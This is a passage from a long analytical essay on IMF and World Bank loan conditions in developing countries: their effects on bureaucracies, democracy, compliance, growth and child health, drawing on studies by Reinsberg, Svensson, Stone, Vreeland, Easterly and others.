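Conditions may do damage that the money does not. *The World System and the Hollowing Out of State Capacity* (Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and colleagues, 2019) examined this in 141 developing countries from 1985 to 2014, using a database of IMF conditions that Kentikelenis and two colleagues built. Its main measure was the same risk guide's rating of bureaucratic quality, converted to a 0–100 scale and averaged over three-year periods.

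They found no significant difference between countries with and without IMF programmes. But among countries with programmes, each additional binding structural condition lowered the rating by an average of 1.24 points in the next period. Quantitative conditions, such as limits on debt, had no significant effect. Neither did the total number of conditions, which suggests that the kind of condition mattered more than the amount of work.

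Reinsberg and colleagues think structural conditions do harm in two ways. Cuts in jobs and pay drive out capable officials, while businesses that stand to lose a subsidy or a protective tariff put pressure on those who remain. Quantitative conditions let the government choose measures that avoid both. The estimates for particular reforms fit this explanation fairly well. A single condition on public employment lowered the rating by up to 4.5 points, and one on privatisation by up to 8.6.

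The IMF may have set more structural conditions where the bureaucracy was already failing. To account for this, Reinsberg and colleagues combined the number of countries borrowing in each period with each country's usual number of conditions to predict how many it would face. They argue that when many countries borrow at once, the IMF has less to lend and sets more conditions to protect its money, regardless of the state of any one country's ministries.

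Many countries still borrow at the same time when the world economy is in trouble. If such times do more damage to the bureaucracies of countries that usually receive many conditions, this method will count some of that damage as an effect of the conditions. The ratings are also judgements by a firm's analysts, who may mark down a country because it is visibly in difficulty. Reinsberg and colleagues therefore checked surveys of firms in 43 countries and found that reports of bribery rose by 2.7 percentage points with each structural condition.

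The direction of these results is more believable than their size. By the largest estimate, three privatisation conditions would lower a country's score by about 26 points out of 100, but many countries had more than three without a drop that large. Kentikelenis told Bocconi University that reforms might still be necessary, but that governments should carry them out according to national priorities and protect the state's ability to regulate.

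### Choiceless democracies

Around 1990 donors began to ask African governments for elections as well as economic reform. Plank pointed out at the time that these demands conflicted, because some of the reforms were "virtually impossible for an elected government to implement". He welcomed the pressure for democracy up to a point, but it also gave donors a say over another large part of public life.

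In a 1999 essay, the Malawian economist Thandika Mkandawire called the result "choiceless democracies". New governments owed the same debts to the same lenders as the old ones. Finance ministries and central banks still controlled economic policy and dealt directly with the IMF and the World Bank, while parliaments were left to approve the agreements. Voters could replace the president, but the next president would sign much the same Letter of Intent. Mkandawire feared that people would lose faith in democracy if it could not change anything they cared about.

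Zambia's 1991 election changed economic policy in the direction the lenders wanted, so we can't tell from it whether Zambians could have voted for a change in the other direction. Rises in the price of maize meal had caused deadly riots in 1986 and 1990. In 1991 voters removed Kenneth Kaunda after 27 years in power. Frederick Chiluba's party had campaigned for market reform and won by a huge margin, and his government soon abolished the maize subsidies that Kaunda had struggled to cut.

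Later writers have used the phrase more loosely. Emerald Expert Briefings' *Africa faces the challenge of 'choiceless democracy'* (2021) applies it to countries where people's fortunes stay much the same when governments change. The Malawian historian Paul Tiyambe Zeleza used it when Malawi's voters brought back Peter Mutharika in September 2025, five years after removing him. In allAfrica's *Once Again, Malawians Have Replaced One Old, Corrupt, and Inept Leader*, he writes that elections there change the leaders without changing how well they govern. However, he blames corruption, favouritism and mismanagement, which are failings of Malawi's own politicians, whereas Mkandawire's claim was about lenders. Disappointing results are poor evidence for that claim, because a government can be free to choose its policies and still choose badly.

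Malawi is also a good test of the original claim, because one of its elections did change a policy. Earlier governments had ended general fertiliser subsidies in the 1990s under pressure from the World Bank. By 1999 Malawi's aid was equal to 89 percent of government spending, by Bräutigam and Knack's figures, which left it less room to defy donors than almost any other government. In the 2004 election campaign, the leading candidates all promised farmers cheaper fertiliser. Bingu wa Mutharika, Peter's elder brother, won and then hesitated. In 2005, after a very bad harvest and under pressure from a parliament he did not control, he introduced a large subsidy.

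Several important donors opposed the programme, and none contributed directly to its cost in the first year. The government paid for it from its own budget. The next maize harvest was about twice as large, helped by better rains. Some donors then began to support the programme.

Voters must have had some influence over economic policy for this to happen, but three things made it easier. Most Malawian families grew maize, so every party wanted their votes. The donors disagreed with each other about subsidies. And the government could afford the first year without asking for more money, although its budget still depended heavily on aid.

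Mutharika also stayed within the broad limits on spending and borrowing that he had agreed with the IMF in 2005, and Malawi qualified for large-scale debt relief the next year. Voters had changed what the government spent money on, but not the limits on how much it could spend. Malawi's policy later changed without an election. Mutharika fell out with donors, who suspended much of their aid, and he refused to devalue the currency as far as the IMF wanted. After he died in April 2012, his vice president, Joyce Banda, succeeded him and devalued within weeks to get the aid restored.

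## Why many conditions were not carried out

Governments often agreed to conditions and did not carry them out. This is the strongest evidence against the view that foreign lenders ruled the indebted states.

*What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) examines World Bank adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995. The Bank's independent evaluators judged that 36 percent of the programmes had failed because the promised reforms had not taken place. In Africa, about half had failed. Yet the Bank paid out almost all adjustment loans in full. Zambia received four loans worth $212 million in the 1980s, and the Bank cancelled less than 2 percent of the money even though the evaluators rated three of the loans as failures.

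The IMF stopped payments more readily. A survey by IMF researchers, cited in Stone's *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), found that 70 percent of programmes in the 1990s broke off at some point because the government had not complied. But these breaks were rarely final. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis observe in *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap* that countries routinely fail to carry out the reforms and then frequently return to the IMF to start again.

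None of these figures is the share of conditions that governments met. An IMF programme can break off over one missed target even if the government has done most of what it promised, and a government can meet every condition of a World Bank loan without much real reform. The rates also depend on who defines success. *A Review of IMF-Supported Lending Programs* (Koeva Brooks, Mühleisen and Steinberg, 2019) reports that the IMF reviewed 133 of its programmes from 2011 to 2017 and found three-quarters of them successful or partially successful, though governments could have missed many conditions in the partially successful ones.

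### Why the threat to stop paying was weak

A lender's threat to stop paying works only if the government believes it. Svensson, in *When is foreign aid policy credible*, explains why a government might not. A donor offers aid in return for a reform that would lose the government support at home. The government decides whether to reform, and the donor then sees what it did and decides how much to pay. By then, withholding aid can no longer change the government's decision, but it can still hurt the poor. A donor that cares about the poor therefore pays, and a government that foresees this has little reason to reform.

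Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2014) gives it as one reason threats to withdraw aid lack credibility.

An invented example, simpler than Svensson's model, follows the same logic. Suppose a loan instalment is worth 5 to the government, and carrying out the reform would lose it 3 in political support. The lender values the reform at 6. It also values making the payment at 4, because the money helps the poor, meets the lender's own spending target and helps the borrower keep repaying older loans. If the lender pays a government that has broken its promise, it loses 1 in reputation.

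| Government | Lender | Government's result | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reforms | Pays | 5 − 3 = 2 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Reforms | Withholds | −3 | 6 |
| Does not reform | Pays | 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Does not reform | Withholds | 0 | 0 |

If the government does not reform, the lender gets 3 by paying and nothing by withholding, so it pays. The government can predict this, and because it gets 5 without reform and 2 with it, it does not reform. If the lender could bind itself to withhold the money unless the government reformed, the government would be choosing between 2 and 0 and would reform, and the lender would get 10 instead of 3. More generally, the threat to withhold is not credible whenever the value to the lender of making the payment (H) is greater than the reputation it loses by rewarding a broken promise (K).

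Aid officials often had reasons to pay out money even when a government had not met the conditions, and these reasons had little to do with the poor. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) describes the pressure on officials to spend their budgets, since money left over at the end of the year could mean a smaller budget the next year. In many country departments of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, as much as 40 percent of the year's spending took place in the last two months. Only 2 percent of the staff in one set of interviews thought that promotion depended on how well their past projects had performed. Agencies also usually assigned money to a country before deciding whether to pay it out, so an official who withheld an instalment could not use it for a better project elsewhere.

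If officials mainly wanted to spend the money, we would expect them to pay whether or not governments reformed. Svensson tested this with data from 200 adjustment programmes and found no correlation between reform and the share of the promised money that lenders paid out. He calls the evidence preliminary. Full payment on a failed programme may also reflect badly written conditions as well as a weak threat to withhold money, because a lender had no good grounds to refuse payment if a government met the letter of its conditions but the reform achieved little.

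Old debts further weakened the threat to cut off lending. A borrower that lost its new loan might stop repaying earlier ones, as Zambia did in 1987, so a lender risked more by cutting off a borrower that already owed it a lot.

A lender could try to reduce H. An early version of Svensson's paper (1995) suggests that donors hand the decision to an agency that cares less about poverty than they do, and argues that this may leave all sides better off. In the invented example, an agency that valued the payment at 0.5 would withhold it from a government that had broken its promise, and governments would learn to expect this.

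Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, proposes making several countries compete for one pool of aid. Paying a government that had not reformed would then leave less money for those that had, so donors would find it easier to withhold aid. Comparing countries would also help donors tell whether a government had acted in bad faith or been unlucky, since a drought or a fall in export prices often affects several countries at once. But the country that reformed least might also be the poorest, and donors would find it hard to withhold aid from it.

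Prior actions avoid part of the problem because the government must act before it receives the money, but they give it no reason to keep the reform afterwards.

### What predicted reform

Dollar and Svensson asked whether the World Bank's own efforts made reform more likely. They started with 272 loans and found full data for 182, of which 117 had succeeded and 65 had failed.

| | Successful programmes | Failed programmes |
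|---|---|---|
| Government came to power in a democratic election | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size, $ million | 160 | 153 |
| Weeks of staff time on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of staff time on supervision | 69 | 101 |

The Bank may have sent more staff to programmes that were already in trouble, so the last row may not mean that supervision did harm. To separate the effect of supervision on success from the effect of trouble on staffing, Dollar and Svensson predicted each loan's staff time from facts such as the country's region, income and population, much as Bräutigam and Knack later did for aid. Estimated this way, neither preparation nor supervision had a significant effect on success.

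Politics mattered more. Dollar and Svensson estimated that a newly elected government had about a 95 percent chance of success, while an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years had about 65 percent, if the two countries were otherwise average. Political instability and deep ethnic division lowered the chances. They concluded that the donors' role was to "identify reformers not to create them".

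Their political measures correctly predicted the results of 75 percent of 220 programmes, only modestly better than the 64 percent or so that predicting success every time would have achieved. They also wrote that their model would have predicted that reform would fail in Indonesia under President Suharto in 1997 and succeed in South Korea and Thailand. They first submitted the paper in November 1998, after Suharto had fallen, so this was not a real forecast.

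The finding about the Bank's efforts is weaker than the one about politics. Dollar and Svensson may have missed an effect of the Bank's work because their estimates for staff time were very imprecise. They also acknowledge that they could not test whether the loans themselves made reform more likely, because every programme in the sample came with one. They did find good evidence that adding conditions or staff rarely rescued a programme that the government did not want.

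### Borrowers with powerful friends

After the IMF suspends a loan over a missed target, its executive board must approve any return to lending and can soften the conditions at that point. Stone expected political favours to affect how long suspensions lasted, and tested this with monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000.

| Tie to a powerful country | Estimated effect on the length of a suspension |
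|---|---|
| Most American aid, compared with least | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone, whose currency France guaranteed | Almost 17 months shorter |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | About a year shorter |
| Voting most like France at the United Nations, compared with least | At least 7 months shorter |

Inflation and domestic credit, which IMF programmes often targeted, did not help predict how long a suspension lasted. Neither did central bank reserves, although a steep fall in reserves made a suspension more likely. Stone concluded that technical targets determined when a programme stopped, but politics determined when it started again.

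In the earlier example, a powerful ally raises H. The United States or France might lose an ally's cooperation if the IMF withheld its money, and both had a lot of influence on the IMF's board. Governments that expected a short suspension also had less reason to comply. Stone found that countries receiving a lot of American aid broke their programmes more often, which fits this explanation.

Some of the estimates are less reliable than others. Egypt received about $2 billion a year from the United States in the early 1990s, while the average in Stone's data was $32 million, so the estimate for American aid depends heavily on one unusual country. The effect of Commonwealth membership could be anything from two weeks to two years. The CFA countries devalued together in January 1994, and many reached agreements with the IMF soon afterwards, which may explain some of their short suspensions.

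Better economic policy could also have shortened suspensions. If members of the franc zone and the Commonwealth had better policies, they should have stayed in good standing longer than other countries, but Stone reports that they did not. However, Stone had no comparable data on structural reforms, and governments missed those conditions more often than the numerical ones. Steinwand and Stone (2007), in *The International Monetary Fund*, reviewed recent quantitative studies and also found substantial evidence that major shareholders influence every stage of a programme.

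Stone's remedy was to give the IMF more independence from its large shareholders. Many of the IMF's critics wanted it to have less, because they thought it already had too little supervision. More independence would make the IMF's threat to stop loan payments more credible, but it would also leave borrowers with fewer people to appeal to when the conditions were bad.

### How governments avoided reforms

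The simplest tactic was delay. In 1995 *The Economist* described a repeated cycle between Kenya and its donors. The government received its yearly pledges, backtracked on reform, and then made a concession just before the next donor meeting. The donors relented and pledged again. Each concession could be real, but a government that made them only before meetings could spread one reform over many years.

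Kenya is also the best-known example of a government selling the same reform repeatedly. The British economist Paul Collier wrote in 1997 that over fifteen years it had sold one agricultural reform to the World Bank four times and reversed it after each payment. The count depends on what one treats as the same reform, since later loans seldom repeated earlier conditions word for word. The general pattern fits the history of Kenya's maize trade. The government promised in the early 1980s to loosen its controls, later relaxed some and reimposed them, and freed the trade only at the end of 1993, after lenders had paid for the promise several times.

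A government could also comply only on paper. In Uganda in the early 1990s, the central government paid grants to primary schools under a programme that donors largely financed and the World Bank helped to monitor. The ministry's accounts looked good because the money left the capital regularly. Svensson and a colleague surveyed 250 schools and found that only 13 percent of the grant money had reached them between 1991 and 1995, and that most schools had received nothing. Local officials and politicians had kept the rest of the money or used it for political activities.

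The central government may have known as little about this as the donors did. When the results came out, it began publishing the amounts and dates of the grants in newspapers, so that parents and head teachers could complain if the money did not arrive. By 2001 schools were receiving about 80 percent of what they were due, and Svensson credits the newspaper notices with a significant part of the improvement. Parents had a stronger interest than the World Bank in whether the money reached their school, and they could check more easily.

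Some borrowers could also get a donor's own companies to lobby against enforcing its conditions. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (2004) models a government that gives a contract to a firm from the donor country. The firm may lose the contract if the donor stops the aid, so it lobbies for the payments to continue. The model explains why the tactic could work, but not how often governments used it.

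### Partial reform and the uses of dependence

Governments carried out some reforms much more fully than others. In *African Economies and the Politics of Permanent Crisis* (2001), the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle argued that they often did this deliberately. Many African rulers stayed in power by giving supporters jobs, licences and contracts. Full reform would have ended these favours, and outright refusal would have stopped the loans that helped pay for them, so partial reform let rulers keep both.

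Some governments made cuts that fell on people with little political power and protected the spending that kept their allies loyal. A government might spend less on clinics and rural roads, which donors would often pay for, while keeping a large cabinet and generous benefits for senior officials. It might also sell a state company to a friend of the president. The lender would record the sale as a privatisation, but the president's network still controlled the company.

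Van de Walle therefore thought the results came from rulers using the programmes for their own purposes, not from lenders' orders or simple defiance. Two decades of adjustment left many of the old political arrangements intact. He thought weak administrations and doubts about the reforms themselves also played a part. Outsiders find it hard to tell these causes apart, because an unfinished reform looks much the same whether the minister sabotaged it or lacked the staff to complete it.

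Politicians in rich countries protected their supporters as well. Killick (1990), in *Problems and Limitations of Adjustment Policies*, notes that Britain urged aid recipients to base energy prices on world prices, but between 1982 and 1987 made its electricity board buy British coal at an average of more than 30 percent above the world price. Cheaper imports would have closed more mines in places that already had high unemployment, and Britain could protect them openly because it did not need a loan. Killick thought the policy might well have been justified on humanitarian grounds, but that Britain should then have been more understanding when poorer governments did the same.

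The French political scientist Jean-François Bayart went further than van de Walle, arguing that African elites had long treated dependence as a resource. Leaders who could raise little money or support at home drew both from their connections abroad, first through trade and colonial rule and later through aid and debt negotiations. In his view, they participated actively in an unequal relationship and used it in several ways, including by deceiving the stronger side.

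Zaire under President Mobutu fits this view well. In 1978 the IMF sent Erwin Blumenthal, a retired German central banker, to help run the country's central bank. He tried to stop the president's circle from taking the bank's foreign currency, and left after about a year. In a 1982 report he warned that Zaire's creditors had no prospect of getting their money back, because corruption would defeat any programme. The IMF approved another loan the following year. Zaire's weak economy and Mobutu's value as a Western ally in the Cold War both helped to keep the money coming.

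Bayart's argument corrects accounts in which African leaders only take orders. It applies much less well to the people those leaders governed, who still owed the money after an elite had taken it. A ruler who was good at exploiting lenders could gain more freedom for himself without giving the country any more control over its economic policy.

### Programmes that asked for too much

The explanations so far assume that governments could have carried out the conditions if they had wanted to, but Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis argue in *Unimplementable by design?* that some programmes were beyond any government's ability. They collected compliance data on 763 IMF programmes between 1980 and 2015 and found that those with more conditions were more likely to break off (*Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable*, The Conversation).

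A long list of conditions can produce many failures even when governments act in good faith. Suppose a willing and competent government has a 95 percent chance of meeting each condition, and the chances are independent. It then has a 36 percent chance of meeting every condition on a list of 20, and a 13 percent chance on a list of 40. The IMF does not require a perfect record, though, since it grants waivers and treats many conditions as benchmarks.

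Kentikelenis and his co-authors attribute the excess conditions to bargaining inside the IMF. The regional department drafts a country's programme, and specialist departments then add conditions on the subjects they care about, with too little regard for local circumstances. Even if each condition is sensible, together they may be more than a small finance ministry can manage, especially if its best economists have left to work on donors' projects.

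A long list of conditions could also reflect a programme's problems rather than cause them. If IMF staff give longer lists to governments they distrust, those governments' programmes will break off more often even if the extra conditions do no harm. Dollar and Svensson found almost the same number of conditions in successful and failed World Bank programmes. Both results can be right, because a missed target may interrupt an IMF loan even when an evaluator would later judge that the main reform had taken place.

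Programmes could also fail because of events outside the government's control. Killick describes what economists call the fallacy of composition. A country that needs dollars can sensibly try to export more of its usual crop, but if many producers do this at once, the price may fall so far that they all earn less than their programmes assumed. The IMF's later review found that overoptimistic forecasts reduced a programme's chances of success. Koeva Brooks and colleagues recommend that the IMF learn more about what a country's institutions can do before it sets targets.

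### Control of the text, the action and the alternatives

Lenders could influence what a government signed, what it then did, and which other policies it could afford. Broken conditions are good evidence that lenders had limited control over what governments did, but much weaker evidence about their influence over what governments signed or could afford.

Lenders had more control over what an agreement said than over whether it was carried out. A government that needed the money had to sign terms the lenders would accept, although it could bargain over the wording and sometimes wanted the conditions itself. To get a reform carried out, lenders needed willing officials in dozens of offices, or a credible threat to punish those who did not comply. In Uganda they had neither at the local level, and in Zaire even having a foreign official inside the central bank was not enough to ensure compliance.

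Lenders tolerated years of poor compliance in Zambia, but when President Kaunda openly broke with the IMF in 1987, they would not finance a different strategy. They could limit the government's alternatives even though they could not control what it did. This suggests that a government could lose much less by quietly evading conditions than by openly refusing them, although Zambia is only one case and its cap on debt payments gave creditors a separate reason to respond.

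Evasion also worked better for keeping old policies than for starting new ones. A ministry could keep its controls on the maize trade by doing nothing. To carry out the Lagos Plan, their own strategy for self-reliance, African governments would have needed new money, trained planners and a public commitment that lenders could not miss. Malawi did introduce its fertiliser subsidy in 2005 against the wishes of several donors, but it could pay for the first year itself.

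Lenders also had slower ways to influence policy. *Conditionality and Aid Effectiveness Re-evaluated* accepts that conditions cannot make an unwilling government sustain a reform. But it argues that donors still influence policy through aid and conditions, and do better when they support reform than when they try to force it. A finance ministry that has discussed a reform with its lenders for ten years may come to believe in it, or promote the officials who do.

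Evasion also harmed democracy. A government that openly rejected a condition had to defend its choice to voters, as Kaunda did. But a government that signed a condition and quietly ignored it told its lenders one thing and its citizens another, and the citizens had no good way to find out which policy they were living under.

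## What the programmes did to growth, health and poverty

The IMF and the World Bank employed far more economists than the governments they lent to, so the policies they asked for might have been better than the ones the borrowers would have chosen. If so, people in the debtor states might have lost control but gained income. Researchers have studied this for more than forty years and still disagree, especially about growth. Countries borrow when they are already in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effects of a programme from the effects of that trouble.

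### Why a plain comparison misleads

Vreeland's *The IMF and Economic Development* uses 1,024 yearly observations of 79 countries from 1970 to 1990. Countries in IMF programmes grew 2.35 percentage points a year more slowly than countries outside them. Vreeland warns that blaming the programmes for the whole gap would be like concluding that aspirin causes headaches because people who take it have them.

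An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose ten countries are in crisis and would shrink by 3 percent a year without a programme, while ten healthy ones would grow by 3 percent. A programme adds one percentage point to the annual growth of any country that takes it. Eight of the crisis countries and two of the healthy ones take a programme.

| | In a programme | Not in a programme |
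|---|---|---|
| Crisis countries | 8 countries, −2% | 2 countries, −3% |
| Healthy countries | 2 countries, +4% | 8 countries, +3% |
| Average growth | −0.8% | +1.8% |

The borrowers grow 2.6 percentage points more slowly than the non-borrowers, even though the programme helped every one of them. Comparing crisis countries only with each other, and healthy countries only with each other, gives the true effect, which is an increase in growth of one percentage point.

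Researchers can make this correction only for differences they can observe. They have data on reserves and deficits but not on a government's determination to fix its economy. Suppose half of the crisis countries have determined governments and economies that would shrink by 1 percent a year without a programme, while the other half have economies that would shrink by 5 percent. Suppose also that the programme now lowers growth by one percentage point. If only the determined governments borrow, their economies shrink by 2 percent and the others by 5, so a harmful programme appears to raise growth by three points.

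The two errors can partly cancel out, because crisis makes borrowers look worse and determination makes them look better. As Vreeland (2003) points out, a researcher who corrects only for the crisis may therefore get a less accurate estimate. IMF officials often blame failed programmes on a lack of "political will", so they too believe that something like determination affects the results.

Vreeland uses a method developed by the economist James Heckman, which has two equations:

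borrow if aZ + v > 0

growth = bX + cP + u

Z is the set of observed facts that predict borrowing, and X is the set that predict growth. P is 1 in a programme and 0 outside one, so c is the programme's effect on growth. The unobserved influences on borrowing and growth go into v and u. If countries that borrow more readily than Z predicts also grow faster than X predicts, then v and u are correlated, and some hidden strength probably affects both. The method estimates that correlation and adjusts c for it. The result depends on assumptions about how v and u are distributed, which are hard to check because nobody observes either.

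The other common method is to predict borrowing from facts such as how a country votes at the United Nations. Bräutigam and Knack used the same method for aid.

### Growth under the programmes

The political scientists Przeworski and Vreeland (2000) applied a version of Heckman's method and found that programmes lowered annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points for as long as a country stayed in one. Countries grew faster after leaving than if they had stayed, but no faster than if they had never joined. By this estimate, a country that spends four years in a programme ends up about 6 percent poorer than it would have been, and does not catch up afterwards.

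Bas and Stone (2013), in *Adverse selection and growth under IMF programs*, found nearly the opposite. The countries most interested in a programme had the worst growth prospects, much as people who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy health insurance. After correcting for this, they estimated that programmes raised growth on average, although they harmed some countries. *Selection Bias and the Output Costs of IMF Programs* also attributes much of the apparent loss of growth to selection.

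The disagreement is largely about characteristics of borrowers that the data don't record. Vreeland's correction implies that borrowers had hidden strengths, while Bas and Stone's implies that they had hidden weaknesses. Both are plausible, since a determined reformer may seek the IMF's help, and so may a finance minister who knows that reserves are lower than the published figure. The average effect changes sign depending on which was more common, so neither estimate can settle whether programmes helped growth.

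William Easterly, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, tried to narrow the range by looking at countries that borrowed repeatedly. If a country kept needing new loans, the earlier ones had probably not solved its problems. *What did structural adjustment adjust?* (Easterly, 2004) examined the 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans from the IMF and the World Bank between 1980 and 1999. The figures below for growth and the terms of trade run from each country's first adjustment loan to 1999.

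| Country | Adjustment loans | Growth per person, % a year | Change in terms of trade, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 18 | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 26 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Argentina | 30 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ghana | 26 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Uganda | 20 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| Average of the 20 | 19 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Average of all developing countries | 7 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Falling export prices hurt Zambia, but Uganda's terms of trade fell almost as fast and its economy grew. The 20 countries did about as badly as developing countries in general. Of the 18 low-income countries that had borrowed most often, 17 ended up in the 1996 debt relief scheme, compared with 8 of the 17 that had borrowed less.

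Easterly uses a World Bank estimate to question whether the heavy borrowers would have done even worse without the loans. In 1992 the Bank estimated that adjustment lending had raised growth in middle-income countries by four percentage points a year. Mexico's income per person grew by 0.4 percent a year over the period, so by that estimate it would have shrunk by 3.6 percent a year without the country's 20 loans. Income per person can fall that fast for a year or two in a debt crisis, but it is hard to believe that it would have done so for a decade or more.

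Easterly also tested whether the loans caused changes in growth in 117 countries, using population, political ties to the lenders' main shareholders and similar factors to predict how many loans each country would get. The estimated effect was positive but tiny and not statistically significant. These factors explained only 27 percent of the variation in lending, as Easterly acknowledges, so the test could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

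He also found, perhaps more importantly, that extreme inflation, badly overvalued currencies and similar problems became rarer across the developing world during the 1980s and 1990s, but no faster in countries with ten adjustment loans than in countries with few or none. Many governments did not carry out their loan conditions, so the slow growth of the heavy borrowers is much stronger evidence against the loans as a way of getting reform than against the reforms themselves.

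### Growth after market reforms

Grier and Grier (2021), in *The Washington consensus works*, therefore studied reforms whether or not a loan had required them. The "Washington consensus" is the package of free trade, privatisation, low inflation and small deficits that the lenders favoured. The researchers found 49 large, lasting jumps in an index of economic freedom among 141 countries between 1970 and 2015, and compared the reforming countries with others. Ten years after a jump, the reformers were 16 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, according to highlights of the paper in Marginal Revolution's *The Washington Consensus Works* (2020). That is about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year.

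Developing Economics' *The Washington Counterfactual* (2021) objects that this line of research compares real countries with "fictitious" ones. Any estimate of what would have happened is fictitious in that sense, including those unfavourable to the IMF. A more serious problem is that Grier and Grier counted only reforms that lasted. A country that opened its markets, fell into a slump and reversed course two years later is not among the 49, so the average probably overstates the benefits of reform. The index also covers property rights and the courts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from measures like those in a typical loan.

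Reform may also slow growth before raising it. Hartley, Pallan and Wheaton (2026), in *Do Market Reforms Cause Growth?*, studied 30 countries whose score on a similar index rose by at least two points, roughly half or more of the distance between a highly regulated economy and a liberal one. Growth changed little or fell slightly in the first few years. The effect turned positive after three to five years, and the gains were large after 10 to 15. Freer trade and finance brought gains sooner than privatisation did. The 30 countries include New Zealand, which reformed without an IMF loan, and India, which had one.

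These results conflict less with Przeworski and Vreeland's than they seem to. An IMF programme usually lasts one to four years, about as long as reforms take to start producing benefits, so growth could easily be poor during the programme even if the policies were sound. The studies still disagree about what happens afterwards, since Przeworski and Vreeland found that growth did not catch up. One explanation is that many programmes ended without much reform.

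Easterly came to think his earlier verdict had been premature. His *In Search of Reforms for Growth* (2019) shows that much of the improvement in policy came after economists had declared the reforms a failure. The share of countries with inflation above 20 percent fell from about 40 percent in 1995 to about 5 percent twenty years later. Growth in Africa and Latin America recovered over the same period, and it tended to improve most in the countries whose policies improved most. He makes no claim about causes. *Washington Consensus reforms and economic performance in sub-Saharan Africa* describes the same sequence among African reformers, whose growth per person fell in the 1980s and 1990s and then improved markedly. Those later years also brought higher commodity prices and debt relief, which would both have helped.

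Even if the reforms eventually raised incomes, many people lived through the bad years first. In Zambia, a child who was five when adjustment lending began was an adult before growth returned.

*Adjustment without Accumulation*, a 2026 Boston University study by Daniel Rinner, Kevin Gallagher and Rebecca Ray, gives less reason to expect later gains from the programmes themselves. It examines investment in buildings, machinery and roads in low- and middle-income countries from 1990 to 2024. It estimates that investment was 14 percent lower by the second year after a programme began than it would have been without one, and more than 36 percent lower by the fifth. In a country that normally invests a fifth of its income, a 36 percent shortfall would be about 7 percent of national income a year.

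The estimates for private investment alone were also negative after the first year, but less often statistically significant. Cuts in public investment may therefore explain much of the fall, which fits Killick's observation that governments looking for savings cut investment first. But a crisis also stops investment, and a country that built too much with borrowed money will build less for years, whoever lends to it. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the researchers' guess at how investment would have recovered without the IMF.

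There are signs that programmes have become less harmful to growth. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Findings, Lessons, and Recommendations* reports no consistent bias towards excessive austerity in programmes from 2008 to 2019. Tim Hirschel-Burns and Marina Zucker-Marques are more critical of the Fund, but their April 2026 review for Boston University, *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, also concludes that programmes have become better at raising growth. The review, which covers 21 academic studies and the IMF's own research, finds that the IMF still underestimates the damage from budget cuts and rarely gets countries to change what they export. A country that keeps exporting the same few raw materials is likely to run short of foreign money again.

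### Children's health and public services

*Adjustment with a Human Face*, a 1987 UNICEF book edited by the economists Giovanni Andrea Cornia, Richard Jolly and Frances Stewart, drew on studies of ten countries, including Ghana, Peru, Botswana and South Korea. In many of them, children's nutrition, health or schooling worsened or stopped improving during the recession and budget cuts of the early 1980s. In others, governments protected children through the same years. Botswana fed children and paid adults to work on public projects during a long drought, and Zimbabwe expanded basic health care.

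Cornia, Jolly and Stewart accepted that indebted countries had to adjust. They wanted lenders to allow more time and money, and governments to move spending from large city hospitals to village clinics, help small farmers, and track child nutrition as closely as inflation. Their ten case studies covered a world recession, so they could not separate the harm it did from the harm the programmes did, and UNICEF gave no single estimate of either. Comparing countries was more informative, because it showed that a government short of money still had some choice about who suffered.

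In *The International Monetary Fund and Neonatal Mortality Rates, 1985-2018*, Pan, Ash and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how IMF programmes affected deaths in the first month of life in 106 countries. Countries move in and out of these programmes, so a standard comparison may treat a country that has just left one as if it were unaffected. To avoid this, Pan and colleagues looked only at the first programme a country entered after 1985, from three years before it to five years after. They compared each new borrower with countries that had not yet borrowed and would not do so for at least five years.

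A country's first IMF programme was associated with a 5.8 percent higher neonatal death rate. In Algeria, which entered a programme in 1989, the rate fell from 24.3 deaths per 1,000 births in 1988 to 21.6 in 1994. If the programme had the average effect there, the rate would have fallen to 20.5 without it, and about 4,300 fewer newborns would have died. Across countries, each additional IMF condition was associated with a 0.032 percent rise in the neonatal death rate, and the average borrower had accumulated 177 conditions after five years.

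The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the programmes caused the deaths. Death rates in the borrowing countries were already moving differently before the programmes began, though this difference stopped being statistically significant once Pan and colleagues allowed each region its own trend. They adjusted for banking crises, wars and income, but a country running out of dollars may struggle to import medicines before the IMF arrives. Countries in deeper trouble may also receive more conditions, which would produce the same pattern even if the conditions did no harm. A conventional method on the same question gave a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues have good reasons to prefer their own method, but the size of the result depends on it.

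The IMF economists Benedict Clements, Sanjeev Gupta and Masahiro Nozaki found better results for social spending, using data on about 140 countries from 1985 to 2009. After allowing for other influences on social budgets, such as the state of the economy, they found that five years in IMF programmes raised public spending in low-income countries by roughly three-quarters of a percentage point of GDP on education and about one point on health. A later study, *Expenditure Conditionality in IMF-supported Programs* (Gupta, Schena and Yousefi, 2020), used data on 115 countries from 1992 to 2016. It found that conditions aimed at particular kinds of spending helped to meet a programme's short-term goals, but conditions that improved how governments ran and controlled their budgets did more to raise education and health spending in the long term.

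Spending as a share of GDP can rise because GDP falls. Pan and colleagues found that income per person was 6.9 percent lower after a first programme. If a government spent 4 percent of GDP on health and kept the amount fixed while the economy shrank by that much, the share would rise to 4.3 percent. That increase is about a third of the gain the IMF economists reported for health, so falling GDP explains at most part of their result.

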